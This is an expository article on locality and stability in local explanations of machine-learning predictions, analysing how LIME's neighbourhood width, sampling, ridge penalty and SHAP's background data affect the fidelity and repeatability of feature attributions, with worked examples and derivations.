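# Locality and stability in local explanations of machine-learning predictions

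## Local explanations, and what locality and stability mean

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave one particular output. It covers that output and perhaps cases close to it, but not the model as a whole. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use local explanations to justify decisions to the people affected and to guide human reviewers. Many explanation methods treat the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording its outputs without using its inner workings.

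*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant. A neural network trained on German credit records rates her as a bad risk with high confidence, and she does not get the loan. An explanation program then scores each entry in her record for its part in the prediction. The top three are the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. Researchers call such a set of scores a feature attribution. Alice would naturally read it as a list of reasons for the refusal, and perhaps of things to change before she applies again.

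One way to get the scores is to build a second, much simpler model, called a local surrogate, that approximates the first one near Alice's record. The surrogate is usually a linear equation, so its coefficients can serve as the scores.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

The best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). More than 21,000 papers had cited that paper by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues. Applied to Alice, LIME works as follows.

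1. The program makes up several thousand applicants by changing entries in Alice's record.
2. It runs the lender's model on each made-up applicant and records the predicted probability of default.
3. It gives each made-up applicant the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is the distance from Alice, and σ is the neighbourhood width, which many papers call the kernel width or bandwidth.
4. It fits a linear equation $g$ to the model's outputs $f$ by minimising the weighted squared error $\sum_i \exp(-D_i^2/\sigma^2)\,(f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2$ over the made-up applicants $z_i$. Only a small number $K$ of features may have a non-zero coefficient. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted those features by least squares.
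5. The coefficients that remain are the explanation. A positive coefficient on loan duration means that the surrogate's probability of default rises with duration among applicants near Alice.

The public software for tabular data differs from this outline in some details. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe its default behavior. It divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. It then makes up 5,000 applicants, picking one of the four bins at random for each feature and drawing a value inside that bin. The surrogate receives a 1 for each feature that lands in the same bin as Alice's and a 0 for each that does not, instead of the values themselves. The software fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

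So the made-up applicants come from the whole range of the data, and most of them are very different from Alice, which means only the weights make the result local.

### What the neighbourhood width changes

With these bins, $D^2$ is simply the number of features on which a made-up applicant falls outside Alice's bin. For a record of sixteen numerical features, the average made-up applicant differs from her on twelve. The formula then gives these weights:

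| Features that differ | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.018 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 12 | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.000006 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

At σ = 10, nearly all the made-up applicants have almost equal weight, and the surrogate is close to a single linear summary of the model over the whole population. At σ = 0.5, a made-up applicant who differs from Alice on four features has almost no weight. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe both extremes in *Explaining the Explainer*. With a very large width, a simple equation has to approximate the model everywhere, which cannot work if the model is complicated. With a very small width, only made-up applicants who share all of Alice's bins have any weight, and the surrogate shrinks to a constant.

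In between, the width can change which features rank highest. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained one prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on a wine data set. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and at σ = 0.1 every coefficient was zero. How much the width matters also depends on where the case lies. *Locally Invariant Explanations* gives a synthetic example from 2022 in which one class forms a band between two regions of the other. Narrow and wide neighbourhoods gave the same attributions well inside a region, but considerably different ones near the edge of the band.

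There is no agreed way to set the width σ. For tables, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) reports the default as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, while Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis of the tabular software has $\sqrt{0.75d}$. With sixteen features, these give 3 and about 3.5. Garreau and von Luxburg's weight formula also has a 2 in the denominator that Ribeiro and colleagues' lacks, so a width from one paper may not mean the same thing in another. For images the default is 0.25. *Green LIME* (2025) still lists the choice of width as an open question about the method.

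### Gradients and SHAP

Gradient attribution needs no made-up applicants. It takes the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature at the case itself, which measures how fast the predicted probability would change if only that feature moved slightly. For images, a map of these derivatives can pick out the contours of an object. The neighbourhood is infinitesimal, so the user has no width to choose. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show in *GLIME* that when an unpenalised linear surrogate is fitted to samples scattered around the case with Gaussian noise, its coefficients become the gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. For some models, though, the gradient is uninformative. A random forest's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero at nearly every point. Gaudel and colleagues call such an explanation useless because the information in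 it is too local.

SHAP, the method behind Alice's explanation, comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players who jointly produce the prediction and divide the credit by a rule called the Shapley value. For any subset $S$ of the features, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep Alice's values and the others take theirs from people in a background data set. The score of feature $i$ is then

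$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

that is, the average change in output when Alice's value of $i$ replaces a background value, over all the orders in which features could join. The scores add up to the gap between Alice's prediction and the average prediction for the background. With sixteen features the sum has 32,768 terms for each feature, and programs usually estimate it from a sample.

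A SHAP explanation therefore depends on the background population. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background mean. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds four numbers, explained at the input 1, 2, 3, 4. Against a background of zeros, the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a hundred random points between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both sets are correct, but the first compares the input with zeros and the second compares it with a typical point.

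SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but it relies much less on closeness than LIME does. Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating the scores, uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but its weights are largest, and equally so, for made-up applicants who keep almost all of Alice's values and those who keep almost none.

### A narrow setting and a good fit

Locality is a setting that determines which region the explanation describes. How well the surrogate describes that region is called adherence, or local fidelity, and has to be measured separately. The usual measure is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the total variation in the model's outputs. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The score means little without the neighbourhood used to compute it. Adherence is only one part of faithfulness,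 the wider requirement that an explanation reflect what the model does.

A small neighbourhood does not guarantee a good fit, even though any smooth curve looks straight from close up. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that a model may be highly non-linear even near the case, and that no faithful linear explanation may then exist. LIME's own procedure can also cause a poor fit. On the wine data, Gaudel and colleagues varied σ for two cases and found that the surrogate never accounted for more than about 60% of the variation in the model's outputs. At the smallest values of σ, the surrogate's coefficients all fell to zero.

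Laugel and colleagues tested the same assumption on credit-default records. They scored each surrogate by how well it reproduced the model's classifications at fresh points in a small sphere around the case, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LIME scored 0.67 at its default width and 0.70 at a narrower width tuned for the data set. They then kept the linear surrogate but drew the samples around the nearest point at which the model's decision flips, and the score rose to 0.85. On a set of tennis results, the narrower width did slightly worse than the default, 0.83 against 0.85. In these tests, the location of the samples mattered much more than how steeply the weights fell off.

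### Two kinds of stability

Suppose that someone runs the program on Alice's record again. The trained network, her record and the prediction are the same, but the program draws a new random sample. In Hwang and colleagues' example, the top three features are now the status of her savings, the status of her checking account and her credit history, none of which was in the first top three. The program lacks repeat-run stability, the property that a method gives the same explanation when it runs again on the same case.

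Alice's case is striking, but explanations differ between runs often enough to matter. Hwang and colleagues tested the same type of network on a larger set of credit records, with 100 background rows per run, and found that the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. LIME's explanations also vary between runs, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described it as "fairly robust to sampling noise". When Tan and colleagues explained one image twice, with 16,384 samples each time, the two explanations overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other set-ups are much steadier. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times per case on four data sets, and on two of them SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run.

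Input stability concerns the explanations of two different but similar cases. Suppose two applicants have the same record, except that one earns a few euros less than the upper quartile of income and the other a few euros more. LIME's tabular software puts their incomes in different bins. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of samples grows, the explanation converges to a value that depends on the applicant only through the bins. Applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, but these two can get completely different ones. Taking more samples would make each applicant's explanation repeatable without removing the difference between them.

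Subhash, Chen and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that people tend to assume an explanation carries over to cases they regard as similar, and can make bad decisions when it does not. If the model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar applicants, though, a faithful explanation should change too, so the concern is explanations that change faster than the model does. Formal scores for stability include indices that compare the surrogates from repeated runs on the same case and, for similar cases, the local Lipschitz measure, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input.

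Papers use "stability" to mean different things. *Green LIME* uses "instability" for different results over multiple runs. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review, notes that authors often use "stability" interchangeably with "robustness" for resistance to small changes in the input. Conti and colleagues review definitions of stability based on similar inputs, then use the same word for variation between runs. Knab and colleagues' survey groups changes to the input, sampling and repeated runs under a single "stability issue". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, separates "consistency", for identical inputs, from "continuity", for similar ones. A claim that a method is "stable" is hard to use without knowing which property was tested.

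### The tension

Locality and stability often conflict. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, ran LIME at many widths on a toy problem with a single input and a curved model. As the neighbourhood widened, repeated runs agreed better but the surrogate fitted the model worse. Narrow neighbourhoods also tend to give similar cases less similar explanations. A lender that narrows σ to stay close to the model's behaviour at Alice's record may get a list of reasons that changes on the next run, or that does not hold for an applicant very similar to her. If it widens σ, the list becomes more stable but increasingly describes applicants who do not resemble Alice. This trade-off does not always hold, since narrowing the neighbourhood on the wine data eventually destroyed the fit as well.

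## Why repeated runs disagree when the neighbourhood is small

Two runs of LIME on the same case differ only because they draw different random samples. How much a slope changes between runs depends on how badly a straight line fits the model in the neighbourhood, how many points have substantial weight, and how widely those points are spread. All three change with the width σ, but their effects on the slope's stability partly offset each other.

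### The sampling error of one slope

If the model's output near the explained case is $a+bu+cu^2$, where $u$ is the distance from the case along a single feature, the best line over a symmetric neighbourhood has slope $b$. The differences between the curve and this line, called residuals and written $r$, have one sign at both edges and the other in the middle. If a run happens to draw more points near the right-hand edge than the left, the fitted line tilts one way. The next run may tilt it the other way.

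With $n$ equally weighted points, the fitted slope differs from $b$ by about $\sum ur/\sum u^2$. The numerator adds up $n$ terms that average zero and have a typical size of about $s_r s_u$, where $s_r$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the residuals and $s_u$ that of the inputs. Its standard deviation is therefore about $\sqrt{n}\,s_r s_u$. The denominator is about $n s_u^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

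$$\text{standard deviation of the slope}\approx\frac{s_r}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}\;s_u},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $n$ so that the formula also covers points with unequal weights $w$. It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single point has all the weight.

As the neighbourhood narrows around a point on a smooth model, the residuals of a linear fit shrink faster than the spread of the inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the residual variance of a straight-line fit to the curve $u+u^2$ as $4h^4/45$ when the inputs are spread evenly between $-h$ and $h$. The residual spread is then about $0.30h^2$ and the input spread about $0.58h$, so with $n$ points the slope's error is roughly $0.52h/\sqrt{n}$, and halving the neighbourhood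 halves it. A narrower explanation of a smooth model is therefore more repeatable if the method draws all its points inside the neighbourhood.

### What LIME's broad sample changes

LIME does not draw its points there. According to the documentation of the lime package for Python, the default for tables without bins is a normal distribution centred on the mean of each feature in the training data, wherever the explained case lies. A smaller σ leaves the sample as it is and takes weight away from most of it. With $d$ features, the share of a broad sample that lies within a distance σ of the case is roughly proportional to $\sigma^d$, and so is the effective sample size. The same factor appears in *Locally Linear Generalized Single Index Regression* (2026), where the estimation error of a linear fit in a neighbourhood of size ε is on the scale $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon^d}$. With a residual spread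 proportional to $\sigma^2$ and an input spread proportional to σ,

$$\text{error of the slope}\;\propto\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sigma^{d/2}}=\sigma^{\,1-d/2}.$$

With one feature, the error still falls as the neighbourhood width $\sigma$ shrinks, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{\sigma}$. With two features, it stays the same. With more than two, it grows, and with six it quadruples each time $\sigma$ halves.

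For a numerical case, put every feature on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, place the explained case at the mean, and draw 5,000 normally distributed samples. Let the model be linear apart from one term, the square of the first feature. With weights $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=5000\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+4}}{\sigma^2+2}\right)^{d},$$

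which is close to $5000\,\sigma^d$ for small σ. Each cell of the table gives the effective sample size and then the error of a slope by the formula above.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 3,727; 0.013 | 2,291; 0.010 | 1,222; 0.007 |
| 2 features | 2,778; 0.015 | 1,049; 0.015 | 298; 0.014 |
| 4 features | 1,543; 0.021 | 220; 0.032 | 18; 0.058 |
| 6 features | 857; 0.028 | 46; 0.069 | 1; no usable slope |
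| Same spread, but all points drawn inside the neighbourhood | 5,000; 0.012 | 5,000; 0.007 | 5,000; 0.003 |

These errors show the trend well but are only rough estimates of size. The formula ignores the tendency of the largest residuals to lie where the inputs are most extreme, and a more exact calculation for this model can differ from it by a factor of a little over two in either direction.

Repeated-run experiments fit this picture fairly well. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber repeatedly explained predictions of Boston house prices and bicycle rentals, and the average standard deviation of the coefficients fell steadily as the sample grew. On the Boston data, an extreme outlier had wider error bars than the average house, as expected if few samples land near it. Adding features had no clear effect on stability, but this does not contradict the picture, because Gruber kept the default width,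 which grows with $\sqrt{d}$. At $0.75\sqrt{d}$, a case at the centre of the data keeps about 59% of the sample with two features and 72% with twelve, so the collapse shown in the table does not occur.

The default avoids the collapse by giving up locality. In *Meaningful Insights*, a doctoral thesis on explaining credit models, Visani (2023) applied LIME to a model with 100 features and got many small coefficients of nearly equal size. Visani attributes this to the nearest and farthest samples being almost equally far away in high dimensions, so the weights barely distinguish them.

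#### Features that are only on or off

The power law applies only when inputs can move gradually closer to the case. With binned tables, words or image segments, each feature either matches the case or does not, and narrowing σ cannot bring the samples any nearer, so the effective sample size falls much faster. For Alice's loan application, which has sixteen features in four bins each, 5,000 samples have an effective size of about 4,800 at σ = 3 and about 110 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the only row with appreciable weight is almost certainly Alice's own record, which the software puts first in the sample.

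The number of samples that theorems guarantee to be enough also grows quickly as the neighbourhood shrinks. For images, and for LIME without a ridge penalty, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a number that grows as $d^7e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the number of segments. Halving the width σ from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies this number by about $7\times10^{20}$. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also concludes that a small width or a long text would require an unreasonably large sample. Garreau and von Luxburg call the poor guarantee at small widths the strongest limitation of their theorem for tables, but consider the theorem satisfactory at the default width, which is large.

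### Models with jumps

Decision trees and forests break the assumption that the fit improves as the neighbourhood narrows. Suppose the output jumps by an amount $J$ at the explained case and is flat on either side. For $n$ inputs spread evenly within $h$ of that case, the best line has slope $0.75J/h$, and the residual spread stays at $J/4$ however small $h$ is. The error of the slope is about $0.43J/(h\sqrt{n})$, which grows as the neighbourhood narrows, even with one feature and every point inside the neighbourhood.

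With local samples, however, the slope grows at the same rate as the error, so the error stays at about $0.58/\sqrt{n}$ of the slope. A lender who looks only at which features rank highest may then see no loss of stability. With LIME's broad sample, the relative error grows in proportion to $\sigma^{-d/2}$.

Most cases lie some distance from the nearest jump in a tree's predictions. Once the neighbourhood is too small to reach that jump, the correct slope is exactly zero in every run. Narrowing the neighbourhood can therefore make the explanation less stable at first, then perfectly stable but uninformative. In Gruber's test on the Boston data, at the default width and with 100 runs each, the coefficients varied far more for a decision tree than for a linear model. With categorical features the difference was visible but much smaller.

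### Two indices for repeated runs

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two scores for how well repeated runs agree. Each score uses $m$ runs on the same case, with at most $p$ features per run, and ranges from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently the runs select the same features. The score for each pair of runs is the number of features with a non-zero coefficient in both, divided by $p$, the number of features in each explanation. The VSI is the average score over all pairs. If two explanations have five features each and share four, the pair scores 80%.

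The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistently features get the same coefficients across repeated runs. Each run in which a feature has a non-zero coefficient gives a 95% confidence interval for it, the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. The feature's score is the share of pairs of these intervals that overlap, even slightly, and the CSI is the average score over features.

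Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a model of Italian loan applications with twenty features, running LIME ten times for one applicant and keeping seven features per run. The VSI was 89 and the CSI 93 with a width of 3 and a ridge penalty of 1, but they fell to 14 and 57 with a width of 1.3 and a penalty of 0.001. Under the weight formula used here, a central case with 5,000 samples would have an effective sample size of about 3,600 at the first width and 150 at the second, so a large loss of stability is expected. But the penalty also changed, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the width. The VSI of 14 is also oddly low, since two random sets of seven features out of twenty would share 35% on average. One possible reason is that the index leaves out features with zero coefficients but still divides by seven.

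Visani's thesis has a cleaner comparison, which changes only the width, from 0.6 to 0.8. It covers three types of model on three public data sets, with ten runs each. The wider setting was generally more stable on both indices, as the scaling predicts for records with more than two features.

### The OptiLIME toy experiment

The best-known demonstration of the trade-off uses only one feature, and the scaling predicts no such loss in that case. For OptiLIME, Visani and colleagues generated 100 points from the curve $x\sin(x)+10$ between 0 and 10, kept 20 at random, and fitted a polynomial of degree 5 to serve as the black-box model. They ran LIME at many widths and measured adherence with $R^2$ and stability with the CSI.

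At all 20 points, the S-shaped curves that they fitted to the results went down for $R^2$ and up for the CSI as the width grew. (Their formula divides the squared distance by the width itself instead of its square, so a width of 0.3 in that paper corresponds to σ of about 0.55.)

The fall in $R^2$ is expected for a smooth curve. They argue that narrow neighbourhoods must be less stable because the standard error of a regression slope rises when the inputs are less spread out. This would hold if the residuals stayed the same size, as they do when measurement noise causes them. But LIME's residuals come from the model's curvature, and they shrink faster than the input spread. The thesis repeats the argument unchanged.

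The index itself offers a better explanation of the curve. Its confidence intervals estimate the residual variance by dividing the weighted sum of squared errors by $n-p$, where $n$ counts every sampled point, including those with almost no weight. Without a ridge penalty, the computed standard error for one feature then works out at about

$$\frac{s_r}{\sqrt{n}\;s_u}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{s_r}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}\;s_u}.$$

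As σ shrinks, $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls but $n$ does not. The intervals therefore become too narrow, shrinking faster than the slopes from repeated runs converge, so fewer intervals overlap.

This effect can be calculated for the quadratic model in the table, with one feature, 5,000 samples and no penalty. As σ decreases from 1 to 0.1, the actual standard deviation of the slope between runs falls from 0.012 to 0.003. The CSI also falls, from 99 to 81, which wrongly indicates that the explanations are less stable. At σ = 0.01, the slopes agree to within about 0.001, but the CSI is 32.

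This is enough to produce a curve like the one in the OptiLIME experiment. Other causes can't be ruled out, because the paper plots the index and not the spread of the slopes. The ridge penalty could also make runs differ, but it would have lowered $R^2$ at narrow widths, where $R^2$ was highest in the experiment. The toy experiment is therefore weak evidence that narrow neighbourhoods make slopes less repeatable. The evidence from models with several features is stronger, and the scaling gives a reason for the effect.

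### When every coefficient is zero

Gaudel and colleagues got an explanation of a wine prediction in which every coefficient was zero at σ = 0.1. They had turned the bins off, so the samples could lie at any distance from the wine. But the data set has 13 chemical measurements, and 5,000 samples spread over 13 dimensions leave none close to the wine. A sample one standard deviation away would have a weight of $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. When they plotted the weights, nearly all of the total was on the explained wine itself.

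A single point does not determine a slope, since a plane at any tilt can pass through it. The ridge penalty decides the matter. LIME's software minimises the weighted squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1 by default. For one feature with true slope $b$, the result is

$$\hat b=b\,\frac{A}{A+\lambda},\qquad A=\sum w\,u^2.$$

The penalty makes the fit depend on the absolute size of the weights. Without it, multiplying all the weights by a millionth would leave the fit unchanged, because the factor cancels. When $A$ is far below λ, tilting the plane increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the best fit is a flat plane.

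The shrinkage begins well before the weights vanish. With the 5,000 samples and four features of the earlier table, a slope keeps about 99.5% of its true size at σ = 1, 87% at σ = 0.5, 12% at σ = 0.25 and less than 0.1% at σ = 0.1. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, for a linear model without bins, LIME recovers the true slopes in the limit of unlimited samples despite the penalty. This is consistent with the formula, since $A$ grows with the number of samples while λ stays fixed. But at σ = 0.1, reducing the shrinkage to 1% would take about 800 million samples.

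The penalty probably also explains why very small widths failed in two tests in Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood*. The first test explained a linear model with slopes of 4, −3 and 5. A linear surrogate fits such a model perfectly in any neighbourhood, so the residuals are zero and the sampling error should be too, yet very small widths did not recover the slopes. Kopper had expected that a small width might fit too much noise, but a linear model's predictions contain none. In the second test, one slope was 5 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it. Widths of about 0.1 to 0.7 recovered it, larger ones averaged the two sides, and 100 repeated fits showed "massive volatility" below 0.1. This model is also exactly linear close to the case, but a penalised slope can still vary there because $A$ depends on how many samples happen to land nearby.

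Visani and colleagues argue in the OptiLIME paper that LIME should drop the penalty, because ridge regression helps with noisy data and a model's outputs have no noise. On their toy curve, setting λ = 0 removed a severe distortion at small widths. Dropping the penalty stops the shrinkage but still leaves too few points in the neighbourhood. Tan and colleagues tried LIME on images without the penalty and found it only slightly more stable at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, because with nearly all the weights close to zero the slopes are barely determined. Removing the weights instead improved stability more, but the explanations were no longer local. Drawing the samples inside the neighbourhood avoids both problems, as a later section explains.

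#### Why the two adherence curves disagree

In the OptiLIME experiment, adherence was highest in the narrowest neighbourhoods, but on the wine data it fell to about 0 there. The experiments differ in the number of features, the penalty and the type of model. With one feature, a narrow neighbourhood still contains hundreds of samples. If the penalty is absent or small, the line can follow the polynomial, and $R^2$ approaches 1 wherever the polynomial has a slope. With the wine data's 13 features and the default penalty, the surrogate predicts a constant, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0.

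The wine model was also a random forest, so the correct local slope could have been zero too, and the empty explanation could have come from either the model or the procedure. Results on smooth models show that the procedure can be the cause. Tan and colleagues explained image classifiers with 2,048 samples per image, and LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. When they drew the samples locally, adherence was much better at the same settings.

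If distance is measured by the number of missing segments, an image with one of its 20 segments switched off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$ at σ = 0.25. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have at most one segment off. The lime package lists cosine distance as its default for images, and with that an image missing half its segments would keep a weight of about 0.25 at the same σ, so a width that leaves samples almost no weight under one distance can be quite broad under another.

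#### The stability of an empty explanation

If every run returns zeros, the runs agree completely. The standard deviation of each coefficient is zero, and any score based on the distance between explanations is perfect. A designer who picked the width using only such a score could end up with an explanation that gives no information about the model.

The indices of Visani and colleagues treat this case differently. All-zero explanations share no non-zero features, so the VSI is 0, and the CSI is undefined because there are no intervals to compare. Scores based on rankings can also reveal the problem if the coefficients are tiny but not exactly zero. At σ = 0.25, Tan and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.4 between the 20 highest-scoring segments of different runs. In an image with 40 segments, two random choices of 20 would overlap by about 0.33.

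## Why similar cases get different explanations when the neighbourhood is small

Taking enough samples makes repeated runs agree, but two similar cases can still get very different explanations. A surrogate with unlimited samples, no bins and no ridge penalty isolates this difference, because its slopes depend only on the model, the case and the neighbourhood width.

### The slope is an averaged gradient

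Suppose the samples follow a normal distribution centred on the explained case $x$, with standard deviation $s$ in each feature. (LIME's weights $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ have the shape of a normal curve with $s=\sigma/\sqrt2$.) With one feature, write each sample as $x+z$. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $z$ with the output, divided by the variance of $z$:

$$b(x)=\frac{E[z\,f(x+z)]}{s^2}.$$

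The normal density $\varphi$ has the property that $z\varphi(z)=-s^2\varphi'(z)$. Substituting this and integrating by parts moves the derivative from the density to the model:

$$b(x)=-\int\varphi'(z)\,f(x+z)\,dz=\int\varphi(z)\,f'(x+z)\,dz=E[f'(x+z)].$$

So the surrogate's slope is the model's own slope, averaged over the neighbourhood. Stein's lemma extends this to each coefficient when there are several features. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* for a variant of LIME that samples in this way. They also show that the variant converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad, a method that averages the model's gradients at noisy copies of the input. In their tests on small neural networks, the two methods already gave nearly the same explanations with 100 samples.

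*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) equivalently describes the averaged gradient as the ordinary gradient of a blurred copy of the model, whose output at each point is the average of $f$ over the neighbourhood. This description also works for surrogates of models with jumps, such as random forests. Averaging a forest's gradients would give zero, but a surrogate is fitted to the forest's outputs, so its slope reflects the jumps. A jump of size $J$ at a distance $t$ from the case adds $\frac{J}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-t^2/2s^2}$ to that slope.

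LIME's broad sample shifts the centre of the average from the explained case towards the mean of the data. If each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the software uses no bins, the weighted samples follow a normal distribution centred at $2x/(2+\sigma^2)$. At σ = 3, roughly the default for sixteen features, the centre lies 82% of the way from the case to the mean of the data. The centres of two applicants' neighbourhoods are then only 18% as far apart as the applicants themselves. Their explanations will tend to be similar, mainly because both describe someone close to the average applicant.

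### What a wider neighbourhood costs

A wider neighbourhood includes gradients from farther away. If the model's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the samples are typically $s\sqrt d$ away from the case in $d$ dimensions, the averaged gradient differs from the gradient at the case by at most $\beta s\sqrt d$. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove a bound of this form for neural networks, with a constant that depends on the size of the network's weights.

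For smoother models, the error is smaller when $s$ is small, because differences on opposite sides of the case cancel to first order. With one feature, the remaining difference is about $\tfrac12 s^2f'''(x)$. In $d$ dimensions, the bound is proportional to $d\,s^2$. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (2018) has the same result in optimisation theory.

A linear model has no trade-off because its gradient is the same everywhere, so every width gives the same correct explanation for every case. For a quadratic model such as $f(x)=cx^2$, the averaged slope is $2cx$ at every width. Similar cases get somewhat different explanations, but widening the neighbourhood neither reduces the difference nor makes the slope less accurate. Widening matters only if the gradient curves or fluctuates within the neighbourhood.

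### How fast the explanation can change

Two similar cases have overlapping neighbourhoods, and their explanations can differ only because of the parts that do not overlap. If the neighbourhoods are normal distributions with standard deviation $s$ and centres a distance $h$ apart, the share that does not overlap is at most $0.40\,h/s$. If the length of the model's gradient never exceeds $G$, the gradients in those parts differ by at most $2G$, so the explanations differ by at most $0.80\,Gh/s$.

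Agarwal and colleagues give a bound that also scales as $G/s$, but their constant of ½ is too small, because the averaged slope of the model $f(x)=G|x|$ changes at a rate of $0.80\,G/s$ at zero.

Another bound uses only the range of the outputs. Differentiating the first formula for $b(x)$ gives

$$b'(x)=\frac{1}{s^2}\,E\!\left[\left(\frac{z^2}{s^2}-1\right)f(x+z)\right].$$

The term in round brackets has an average size of 0.97. If the output stays between $-F$ and $F$, the slope therefore changes at a rate of at most $0.97\,F/s^2$. Wang and colleagues prove the bound for any number of features with the looser constant 2. For a predicted probability, $F$ can be set to ½, because subtracting ½ from every output leaves the slopes unchanged. The limit is then about $0.48/s^2$, and halving the width $s$ quadruples it.

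How close the actual rate comes to these upper limits depends on the model. Averaging cannot make a smooth model's gradient change faster than β, so the instability of its explanations levels off as the neighbourhood shrinks. Near a jump of size $J$, however, the slope changes at a rate of up to $0.24\,J/s^2$, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. Narrow neighbourhoods are therefore a much bigger problem for input stability with tree-based models than with smooth networks.

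The bounds assume unlimited samples, so they leave out sampling error, which shrinks with the neighbourhood's width when a smooth model is sampled locally. This may explain why one experiment seems to contradict them. Agarwal and colleagues explained a network trained on bankruptcy records, compared each company with ten slightly altered copies, and found that narrower neighbourhoods needed fewer samples to give similar explanations. The network was also small, with ten smooth units per layer, so its gradient may have changed little between a company and its copies.

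### A worked example

The model $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(20x)$ is a straight line with a small ripple. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.1, but it repeats every 0.31 units and is steep enough to reverse the slope. The exact slope is $1+2\cos(20x)$. Averaging it over a neighbourhood with standard deviation $s$ gives

$$b(x)=1+2e^{-200s^2}\cos(20x).$$

The table gives the range of slopes over all cases, then the changes in output that the slope at $x=0$ predicts for a small step and a large step.

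| Neighbourhood | Slopes over all cases | Slope at x = 0 | Predicted change, step of 0.01 | Predicted change, step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s close to 0 | −1 to 3 | 3.00 | 0.030 | 1.500 |
| s = 0.05 | −0.21 to 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.022 | 1.107 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.013 | 0.635 |
| s = 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Actual change | | | 0.030 | 0.446 |

With a very narrow neighbourhood, the slope is 3 at $x=0$ and −1 at $x=0.157$. These two similar cases get opposite explanations, and both are correct for very small changes in $x$. Widening the neighbourhood to $s=0.1$ changes the slopes to 1.27 and 0.73.

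For a step of 0.01 from $x=0$, the narrow slope predicts the change almost exactly, while the wide slope ($s=0.1$) predicts less than half of it. For a step of 0.5, the narrow slope predicts more than three times the actual change, and the wide slope is much closer. The wide slope predicts better once the step exceeds about 0.087, slightly less than the width of its neighbourhood.

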